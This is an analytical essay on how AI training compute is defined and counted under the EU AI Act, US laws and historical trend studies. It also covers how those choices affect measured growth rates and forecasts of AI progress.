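A legal threshold applies to one model at a time, whereas a company's accounts cover all its models together. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP brings extra duties for its provider (roughly, whoever puts it on the European market under their own name). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The example model's cumulative training total is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP and its development total is about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so whether these duties apply depends on which compute the law counts.

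Article 51 of the Act refers only to "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The preamble extends this to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" (European Commission, *Recital 111*). Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and it does not mention searches or failed runs.

The European Commission set out a more detailed reading in July 2025, in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose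 AI models under AI Act* reports that in practice the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 without changing the threshold. The amending regulation was adopted on 29 May, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The consolidated text of 27 July, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, keeps the threshold at 10^25 and still requires the Commission to adjust it when technical progress makes that necessary.

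### Two European definitions

The annex defines "training compute" in two ways:

- For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.
- For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model.

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models. The narrower definition matters at a lower threshold. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If a developer trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens generated by a 10-billion-parameter teacher model, training takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold, and generating the text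 takes 3 × 10^23. Under the narrower definition, generating the text probably doesn't count, because it only prepares data for the parameter updates.

The definitions also affect companies that modify someone else's model, because a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The European Commission says in an FAQ that this should happen only in exceptional circumstances. For the example model, a third is about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 3.5 trillion tokens. But a modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original total must use a third of 10^23 FLOP, enough for only about 55 billion tokens. The developer can therefore raise the modifier's limit more than sixtyfold by publishing the total.

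### What providers must count

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It gives these examples, and says that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves:

| Compute | Counted? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the weights | Yes | In pre-training, fine-tuning or any other stage |
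| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data is public | Includes discarded samples |
| Training weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes | Covers merging, averaging and initialisation |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | Must be purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | No | Must help only through lessons that people learn |
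| Training a teacher for distillation | No | Running the teacher is a separate matter |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | These models guide or score the main model's training |
| Recomputing activations (intermediate results) to save memory | No | |

Under the rule for synthetic data, the compute used to generate rejected samples also counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. For the example model, a filter that passed only a quarter of the teacher's text would raise this item from 2 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

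Compute used to generate public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. The exemption is reasonable for text collected from the web, but it seems to let a developer lower a model's total by publishing synthetic data that the developer generated. The annex does not specify whether the data must already have been public when training began.

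Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test, which would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts and self-play meet the second condition because their value depends on the model learning from them. Text that a teacher wrote in advance meets neither condition, since the developer could use it for other models. Under this test, the example model's total is 6.51 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 6.71 × 10^24 under the Commission's rule.

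Both approaches count the compute used to train merged weights, so a merged model can look more capable than it is. If a developer merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the result is over the European threshold, but Erben and colleagues point out that its capabilities do not grow in proportion to the compute. They also warn that counting such techniques in full could discourage developers from using them.

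The Commission's list exempts the training of a reward model but does not address running one to score rollouts. This compute counts under the general rule because the scores shape the updates. Safety training also counts, because it changes the weights, but safety evaluations do not. A developer just below the threshold therefore has an incentive to do less safety training, as Casper and colleagues warned, but no similar reason to cut back on testing.

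It is also unclear when the count ends. The recital covers compute only up to deployment, but the European Commission asks providers to monitor compute throughout the model's life, including after release. The example model is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold. If training after deployment counts, the model would stay below the threshold through six more rounds of reinforcement learning as large as the first, and a seventh would put it over.

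### The 30% margin

Providers can choose how to measure compute, as long as they believe the true total is within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission allows this margin partly because providers must make their first estimate before the main pre-training run starts. Providers must document their assumptions and give the total to two significant figures in any notification.

A provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, even though the margin means the true total could be below 10^25. The true total could also be as high as 10^25 when the estimate is lower, down to about 7.7 × 10^24. The example model's estimate of 6.7 × 10^24 is below that level. If three-quarters of the teacher's text had failed the filter, the estimate would be 7.3 × 10^24, which is still below it.

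The 30% margin is hard for outsiders to meet. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples from chip-hours. If everything else is exact, that assumption keeps the error within the margin only when true utilisation is between 35% and 65%, and many training runs fall below that range. Developers should find the margin easier to meet because they can measure their own utilisation, but they need a measure that leaves out recomputed activations, which the rule excludes.

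Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report two compute estimates, one from hardware and one from parameters and tokens, and to compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one. The Commission requires only one method, so it has no second estimate to check against the first.

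The annex also misstates when the simple rule, 6 × parameters × tokens, applies. According to a footnote, the rule is suitable when a model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. The footnote should use the model's width instead of its parameter count, because width determines how much compute attention adds at a given text length. A typical 1-billion-parameter transformer is about 2,000 wide. It easily meets the footnote's condition, yet attention adds 33% to its training compute with 8,000-token texts and more than 500% with 131,000-token texts. A provider of a small model who relied on the footnote could unknowingly miss the 30% standard.

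### How the rule treats distilled models

The annex explicitly excludes the compute used to train a teacher from the student's cumulative total, even if the teacher and the student are legally the same model. Compute used to run the teacher to generate text for the student does count, unless the text is public. If the teacher instead supplies probabilities for each token, the annex has no specific rule, but the compute falls under the general one because it contributes to the student's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would also count this compute.

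The European total for the 10-billion-parameter student, which learned from a 100-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities, is therefore 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, most of it for running the teacher.

A smaller variant of a larger model can share its legal status without the larger model's compute counting toward the variant's total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that smaller variants are still general-purpose models if the larger model met the test. That concerns legal status under the 10^23 FLOP criterion, while the annex deals with the compute total for the 10^25 threshold.

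In its guidelines, the European Commission regards everything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to separate. If a company distils its own large model, the resulting student model may therefore be legally part of the original, with the same duties. Different rules apply if another company trains the student.

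This leaves open the loophole that Casper and colleagues described, in which a developer keeps a large teacher private and releases only the student. The guidelines do not specify whether a student with its own pre-training run is "downstream" of the teacher's run. The Commission could still designate the student as a model with systemic risk even if its compute fell below the threshold, but it would first have to find out that the student was capable enough to qualify.

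### American definitions

American rules have used a higher threshold and given less detail about what counts toward it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It did not specify which training stages to include and did not mention synthetic data, searches or failed runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

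California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and is more specific about later stages. Its total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The singular "run" suggests that earlier experiments and discarded attempts do not count, but the law does not expressly exclude them. It also has no rule on compute used to generate data or run a teacher model.

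New York's legislature first passed a different test in its RAISE Act. A model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. A separate clause covered models distilled from such a model at a cost of more than $5 million, which would have included some models with a small compute total of their own. Like California's definition, the original New York test did not mention architecture search or failed runs. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

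These gaps don't affect the example model, since even its development total is less than a quarter of 10^26 FLOP, but they could matter for larger models. If the ratio of experimental compute to final-run compute were the same as for the example model, any model with a final-run total above about 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have a development total above 10^26. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, so some leading models may well fall between those two figures.

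### The example model under the European rule

The table applies the guidelines to each part of the example model, assuming that its teacher's text is not public and that people studied the results of the experiments.

| Part | FLOP | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, with rollouts | 5.12 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Synthetic data from the teacher | 2 × 10^23 | Yes |
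| **European total** | **6.71 × 10^24** | |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Architecture search | 3.6 × 10^23 | Probably not |
| 200 trial runs | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Abandoned run | 3 × 10^24 | Probably not |

The abandoned run is not on the Commission's list. The developer started again from scratch, so the model contains none of that run's weights and could have benefited only from what people learnt from it. If the developer had resumed from a checkpoint instead, the training up to that checkpoint would count.

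The model stays below 10^25 because of the exclusion for work that only produces lessons for people. Experiments and discarded work make up 70% of its development total, and counting just 55 of the 200 trial runs would put it over the threshold. Counting the architecture search and the abandoned run, but none of the trials, would bring the total to 1.007 × 10^25. Including the teacher's training would also put the model over the threshold, at 1.27 × 10^25.

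### Whether lessons learnt by humans should count

The best argument for the exclusion is that the threshold is meant to identify capable models, and counting search compute would give identical models different totals. If it counted, the example model would be over the threshold, while an equally risky copy made from its published settings would be under it. Counting the compute behind past lessons would also require a cut-off date, because the developer's current methods rest on years of earlier research, much of it by other companies.

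Predictability is a weaker argument. A provider has to estimate its total before the main run starts, but by then most of the trial runs are over and it could add up their compute from its logs. It would be harder to divide the compute from experiments that served several models.

A court could, however, read the recital more broadly than the Commission does. The recital covers activities "intended to enhance" capabilities, whether or not they succeed. Trial runs improve the final model, and the developer of the example model ran 200 trials for that purpose.

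The exclusion also seems inconsistent with the rule for discarded samples. Ninety rejected samples count because the developer needed them to find the best ten. By the same reasoning, 199 rejected trial runs should count if the developer needed them to find the best settings. The ten chosen samples become training data, while the winning trial contributes only a few numbers, such as a learning rate. This difference is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't depend on whether a human learnt from the results.

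The European Commission excludes research compute that enhances capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans". But in an automated search, a program compares the candidates and picks the winner, and developers can tune hyperparameters in the same way. If a program had run all 200 of the example model's trials and passed the best settings straight to the final run, the trials would count under a strict reading, and the total would be 1.87 × 10^25 FLOP. If an engineer had read the results and typed in the same settings, the total would be 6.71 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the resulting model would be the same. This question will arise more often as developers hand over more experiments to language models.

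The test proposed by Erben and colleagues avoids the problem because neither of its questions depends on who did the learning. A trial run whose weights the developer discards neither updates the final model nor produces training inputs that depend on that model's state, so its compute isn't counted, even if no person ever looks at the run. This exclusion suits a threshold meant to indicate capability. Erben and colleagues also list singling out the developers with the most resources as an advantage of compute thresholds. The development total is the better measure for that purpose, since it includes the experiments that only a well-funded developer can afford.

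Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they thought 10^25 would capture too many models. The example model would then be exempt under every way of counting. The dispute over lessons would instead affect larger models, such as one whose final run took 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A provider whose total exceeds 10^25 FLOP can still argue in its notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission will consider, among other things, how far the total exceeds the threshold. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply unless the Commission accepts it. If a court decided that trial runs count, the example model's developer could point out that more than half of its 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP went into small models that it never released.

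## How the choice changes comparisons of systems over time

The European rule gives all providers one definition. But an analyst who compares models from different years has to use papers, company posts and outside estimates that counted different things. If the mix of definitions changes from year to year, that also changes the measured trend.

### The 2018 trend and its one search

The best-known growth rate comes from a 2018 post in which OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since about 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. OpenAI set out to measure the compute used to train a single model rather than bulk computing power, because limits on parallel work restrict how much compute one model can use, however many chips a company owns.

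The point on OpenAI's chart for Zoph and Le's architecture search does not fit that aim, because it sums the compute for all 12,800 networks in the search, while OpenAI's calculations for AlexNet, VGG and most other models count one run each. The limit on parallel work mostly does not constrain a search, because many candidates can train side by side. For Google's translation system, OpenAI multiplied the compute of the run in the paper by about 32 to allow for the production version's much larger dataset.

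As a rough test of how much the search matters, the table shows a straight-line fit, on a logarithmic scale, to the eleven results with published calculations plus AlphaGo Zero, each dated by first publication.

| How the search enters | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole search, 22 petaflop/s-days | 3.3 months | 13 times |
| Left out | 3.3 months | 12 times |
| Winning network's training only, about 0.01 petaflop/s-days | 3.9 months | 9 times |

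When the compute for the whole search is counted, the result lies close to the trend line through the other results, so leaving it out changes the trend little. Counting only the winning network's compute puts the result more than a thousand times below the line and noticeably slows the trend.

A trend in compute can depend heavily on what one system's total includes. AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or 18.2 doublings in 61 months. From these two systems alone, the doubling time is 3.4 months. Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's compute was self-play, which belongs in the total. An analyst who counted only the updates to its weights would get an increase of about 1,200-fold and a doubling time of almost six months.

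### A stall that depended on one program

In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) argued that growth in the largest training runs had stopped around when OpenAI published its post. The largest runs less than doubled in size between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's.

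That conclusion depended partly on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained a league of AlphaStar agents that played against one another, and readers of Lyzhov's post disagreed about how to count them.

| Estimate | Agents | Days | TPUs per agent | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier calculation, from DeepMind's blog post | 600 | 14 | 16 | 50% | 2.4 × 10^24 |
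| Lyzhov, from DeepMind's later paper | 12 | 44 | 32 | 33% | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| A reader's correction to Lyzhov | 12 | 44 | 32 | Not stated | 6 × 10^22 |

With the highest estimate, the 2018 trend would have been roughly on track. Lyzhov thought that estimate came from a misreading, because the 14 days covered the whole league and DeepMind added agents along the way, so the 600 agents had not all trained for 14 days each. The correction was needed because Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with the boards that carry several of them. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, mostly because of the number of agents and how long each one trained. Even the lowest estimate covers more than one agent, which is reasonable for agents that learned by playing one another.

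### What the 2022 analysis changed

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise with 123 systems, where OpenAI had used 15. Their doubling times, in months, were:

| Period | All models | Regular-scale models | Large-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
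| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 |

The large-scale models start with an early version of AlphaGo in September 2015. For OpenAI's period, the estimated doubling time is 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2), close to OpenAI's 3.4. Over the whole decade, the doubling time is 5.7 months, or growth of about 4.3 times a year. Over five years, compute would grow about 200,000 times if it doubled every 3.4 months, and about 1,500 times if it doubled every 5.7 months.

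The whole decade has a longer doubling time than either part of it because the two fitted lines do not meet. The first line, pulled up by a few very large models, ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Averaging the two doubling times would not account for this drop.

Sevilla and colleagues say their analysis differs from OpenAI's in that it includes more systems, covers a longer period and separates out large-scale models. They say that either the longer period or the separation is enough to explain the difference in results. The longer period would explain it if a single trend slowed down after 2017, and the separation would explain it if a distinct group of large-scale models appeared in late 2015 and OpenAI mixed them with the ordinary ones. They prefer the second explanation because the single trend stopped holding after 2017, as Lyzhov had found, and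 because the large models seem to reflect a sharp rise in funding. But they first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

There is no evidence that architecture search explains the gap between the two datasets. Sevilla and colleagues state that their dataset contains only final training runs, because papers often do not report the others. But it seems to include Zoph and Le's architecture search, because it lists a network from their paper as a borderline large-scale model, and training that network alone would have used hundreds of times too little compute to qualify. If both datasets include this search, it cannot explain the gap.

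Two other programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have a clearer effect because they used far more compute than anything before them when they appeared in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues separately analyzed models that set a new compute record between 2016 and 2022. With the two programs included, their text gives a doubling time of one year, while their table gives 8.5 months. Without them, the table gives 7.5 months, and the trend line fits much better, explaining 93% of the variation instead of 66%. Excluding them also raises the number of record-setters from seven to nine, since later models no longer have to exceed AlphaGo Zero's compute.

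AlphaGo Zero makes OpenAI's trend line steeper because it came near the end of the period OpenAI studied, but it makes the trend line in the 2022 record analysis flatter because it comes near the start of that analysis's period.

To allow for errors in the estimates, Sevilla and colleagues refitted the line 1,000 times, each time multiplying each estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2. This accounts for errors that are equally likely in any year, but not for a definition of total compute that gradually widens.

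### When the ratio changes

Suppose that every developer's development total is five times its final-run total. A chart of development totals then lies five times higher than a chart of final runs, but rises at the same rate. If the ratio changes, the growth rate changes too:

Yearly growth of development totals = yearly growth of final runs × (last ratio ÷ first ratio)^(1 ÷ years)

In the next table, final runs grow fourfold a year while the ratio rises steadily from 2 to 10.

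| Year | Final run | Ratio | Development total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 4.5 | 72 |
| 3 | 64 | 6.7 | 428 |
| 4 | 256 | 10.0 | 2,560 |

If the ratio of total development compute to final training compute rises from 2 to 10 over four years, it grows by a factor of 5^(1/4), or about 1.5, each year. If final training compute also doubles every 6 months, total development compute grows about sixfold a year and doubles every 4.6 months. If the ratio instead fell from 10 to 2 over four years, total development compute would grow only 2.7-fold a year.

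A dataset that mixes the two kinds of total can also misstate growth. If its early entries count only the final training run and its later entries count all development compute, at five times the final run, then fourfold annual growth over four years will look like about sixfold annual growth. This will happen even if each developer's ratio of development compute to final-run compute has stayed the same.

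Few developers have published their ratio of development total to final runs more than once, but the Allen Institute for AI's energy records provide two measurements. Its development total was about 1.5 times the final runs for the OLMo models up to 2025 and 5.2 times for Olmo 3, so the growth factor for development totals was about 3.5 times that for final runs. One non-profit's records cannot establish a trend for the industry, but they show that it is not safe to assume the ratio is constant.

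### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A difference in ratios can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival of the example model had a final-run total of 10^25 FLOP and a development total of 1.5 × 10^25. The example model's totals are 6.51 × 10^24 and 2.207 × 10^25, so it ranks below the rival by final run and above it by development. The ranking reverses whenever the model with the smaller final run has the higher ratio and the ratios differ by a larger factor than the final runs do. Here the ratios differ by a factor of 2.3 and the final runs by a factor of 1.5.

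Whether OpenAI's GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 probably depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5's final run took less, but thinks its development as a whole probably took more, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. New post-training methods reduced the compute needed for the final run, but getting them to work took a lot of testing.

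The evidence for the reversal is indirect. The $9 billion was a projection, and both sums cover everything OpenAI developed. If OpenAI developed GPT-4.5 mainly in 2024 and GPT-5 mainly in 2025, GPT-5 cost more as long as its share of 2025 spending was at least 56% of GPT-4.5's share of 2024 spending. The 2024 figure is also based on the assumption that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. If it spread them over four, the figure would be $7 billion and the threshold would rise to 78%. The reversal would still be plausible, but the evidence for it would be weaker.

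A chart of GPT models that counts only final training runs would show compute falling from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, although OpenAI had previously increased it about 100-fold with each full generation. A chart of R&D spending would show an 80% rise over the same period, and both charts could be correct.

Comparisons over time depend on which models are chosen as well as which compute is counted. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the best-performing models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year, or about 56-fold in the two and a half years since GPT-4's release. The models with the most compute were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was among the largest but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

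### Efficiency gains and the search behind them

Analysts also measure how the compute needed to reach the same result falls over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, meaning that its top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

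| Network | Reduction in compute since AlexNet |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet, first version | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 25 times |
| EfficientNet | 44 times |

EfficientNet came partly from an architecture search, and Hernandez and Brown list search among the causes of the 44-fold gain, but they did not count the compute the search took. They list as a limitation that they measured final training runs, and say that architecture searches widen the gap between the compute for those runs and total training compute. They add that some improvements narrow this gap by making a model less sensitive to its settings and so easier to tune.

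A small search would cancel the gain for the developer who ran it. AlexNet took about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP by OpenAI's count, so a 44-fold reduction leaves 1.1 × 10^16. A search of 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, about as much as three of Zoph and Le's 12,800 candidates took, would use up the whole saving. A developer who copies the finished design still gets the full 44-fold reduction. Development totals cannot be compared fairly, because nobody counted AlexNet's trial runs.

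Without EfficientNet, the gain is 25-fold by 2018, but the rate of improvement is the same, with the compute needed halving about every 16 months. Other choices affect the result more. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would have cut the 44-fold gain to 30-fold. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four.

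One of Hernandez and Brown's supporting examples mostly reflects a difference in what is counted. They list OpenAI's Dota 2 programs as a fivefold efficiency gain in two months, from OpenAI Five (770 petaflop/s-days) to Rerun (150). But only OpenAI Five's total includes the ten months of design changes that Rerun relied on. OpenAI Five had used 820 petaflop/s-days before OpenAI switched it off, and adding that to Rerun's 150 gives 970, which eliminates the gain. Hernandez and Brown warn that their figures for Dota and Go cover short periods and single research groups.

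"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" multiplies a 25-fold gain in training efficiency by 300,000-fold growth in compute to estimate that "effective" training compute rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. The two factors have to cover the same kind of compute. If the growth figure included the compute used for an architecture search, and the efficiency figure included the gain from the design it found, the product would count the search twice, as extra compute and as extra efficiency.

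More recent estimates of efficiency gains are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, against about 1.7-fold for AlexNet-level classifiers. If the compute figures behind such a rate cover only final training runs, the rate measures how fast the compute needed to reproduce a trained model is falling, and leaves out the compute used for experiments.

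### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

In the December 2026 disclosure about Claude, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of them took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The figure very probably includes post-training, which matters for any dataset that uses the figure. The main evidence is backslashN's second-hand report of a Twitter reply from McCandlish, and anyone compiling such a dataset should cite the reply itself. 机器之心 also reports that Kaplan contrasts total training compute with pre-training loss, which would make little sense if the total covered only pre-training.

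Neither account specifies whether the figure covers generated data. Vladimir Nesov suspects that Anthropic continues to pre-train existing models. If so, it also matters whether the figure includes the earlier training. The word "most" also allows exceptions, and Nesov thinks the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP.

If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, they have also overestimated its growth. Suppose a dataset is right about 2023 but four times too high for 2026. This multiplies the apparent yearly growth by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, so a true growth rate of 3 times a year would look like 4.8 times a year.

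Kaplan attributes most of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If final runs stay below 10^26 FLOP while research spending keeps rising, a chart of final runs will show a shrinking share of the compute behind each new model. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, since it has been asking for the American threshold to be lowered from 10^26 to 10^25.

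Repeated snapshots of compute allocation, like the one from Anthropic, would show whether the ratio is rising only if they listed final runs separately.

### Making a mixed dataset comparable

An analyst who wants to fit a trend to figures from many sources can proceed as follows.

1. **Choose one total.** For a trend in the size of training runs, this is normally the final-run total, including post-training.
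2. **Record what each figure covers.** Give pre-training, post-training, generated data, search and trial runs a column each, and write "unknown" where the source does not specify.
3. **Convert the units.** Multiply petaflop/s-days by 8.64 × 10^19 and double any count of multiply-adds.
4. **Move searches and trial runs to their own columns.** If the final run's compute is unknown, estimate it with a range or leave the entry out.
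5. **Treat inherited weights and self-generated data alike everywhere.** Add a base model's training to every model built on it, and include self-play and rollouts for every model that learned from them.
6. **Do not fill gaps with a standard multiplier.** It would assume the constant ratio that the data ought to test.
7. **Fix the selection rule before fitting.** All notable models, record-setters and best performers give different trends.
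8. **Check whether coverage changes with time.** If post-training is "unknown" for most recent models and present for older ones, the trend will be too flat.
9. **Fit the line several times.** Leave out the largest entries, use the low and high ends of doubtful ones, move the start and end dates, and publish the range of growth rates.

The table applies the steps to some of the results above.

| Result | Published figure | What it covers | Entry as a final-run total (FLOP) |
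|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0058 petaflop/s-days | One run | 5 × 10^17 |
| Zoph and Le's best network | 22 petaflop/s-days | Search over 12,800 networks | 9 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^18, estimated |
| AlphaGo Zero | About 1,700 petaflop/s-days | Self-play and updates | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| OpenAI Five | 770 petaflop/s-days | Ten months of training, with weights carried over | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| Rerun | 150 petaflop/s-days | One run from scratch | 1.3 × 10^22 |
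| Most 2026 Claude models | Below 10^26 FLOP | Training, very probably with post-training | Upper limit only |

Zoph and Le's entry changes most, by a factor of at least 400. The figure of 10^26 FLOP for the Claude models is an upper limit, so plotting them at that value would repeat the overestimate that Kaplan set out to correct. The totals for OpenAI Five and Rerun both meet the definition of a final-run total, but an analyst measuring efficiency should still leave that pair out because only one of the totals includes the design work.

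## Which compute total forecasts of AI progress use

Some forecasters estimate how large a training run a given level of capability would take and when a developer could afford one, so they need final-run totals. Others estimate how fast researchers will find better methods. This requires data on R&D compute, because the pace depends partly on how many ideas researchers can test. Several recent forecasts do both, with a separate term for each.

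### When a large enough run becomes affordable

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long the trend that OpenAI had published earlier that year could last. The compute used in the largest training run was growing about tenfold a year, while compute became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and set the limit at $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. If the trend continued, the cost would reach that limit in five to six years. A private company with a limit of $20 billion would reach it in roughly four.

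The $10 million includes experiments before the final run. Carey put the final run alone at around $3 million. Starting from $3 million would delay reaching the limit by only seven to nine months, because costs were rising so steeply. The limit may also need to cover more than the final run, since the Manhattan Project's budget paid for a whole programme. If a final run is 30% of a project's cost, as in Carey's figures, a $200 billion budget would leave $60 billion for the final run.

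The best-known forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the FLOP needed to train a transformative model, meaning one with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She based the estimates on comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. To forecast when such a run would become affordable, Cotra projected the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms and the most that anyone would pay for a single run. She assumed this maximum would be $1 billion by 2025 and would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

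The spending figure has to cover a single training run, because the biological estimates do. Final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a forecaster who used a company's whole R&D compute budget in such a model could overstate spending on the run by a factor of ten. When spending doubles every two years, a tenfold increase takes 6.6 years. The error would move the forecast date by less than that, because cheaper chips and better algorithms also let the same money buy a larger run.

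Experiments affect this kind of forecast only through the efficiency trend, which the forecaster extrapolates from the past.

### How fast methods improve

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, also for Open Philanthropy, calculates the efficiency trend instead. In the model, research labour and compute for experiments produce better algorithms. Better algorithms and larger training runs produce more capable AI, which adds to the labour by taking over some of the research. The model therefore treats compute for the largest training run, which helps determine what AI can do, separately from compute for experiments, which helps determine how fast algorithms improve.

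The compute forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, divides a fictional leading company's compute among uses that include training, serving customers, research experiments, generating data and running AI assistants. Over time the company moves compute away from pre-training and serving customers and toward research and generating data, and a chart of only final training runs would omit most of that shift.

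Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple formula for the research part in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

Speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast employees work. A value of 4 means that each does four hours' work in one, which is worth much more than having four times as many employees. The compute is what the company uses for experiments, so final runs should come out of the R&D total first. The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds two other pairs somewhat plausible:

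| Exponents (labour, compute) | Labour doubles | R&D compute doubles | Both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 1.46 times | 1.37 times | 2 times |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.62 times | 1.23 times | 2 times |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.23 times | 1.62 times | 2 times |

Better algorithms are only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to them and one-third to larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their old rate:

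Speed of overall progress = ⅔ × speed of algorithmic progress + ⅓

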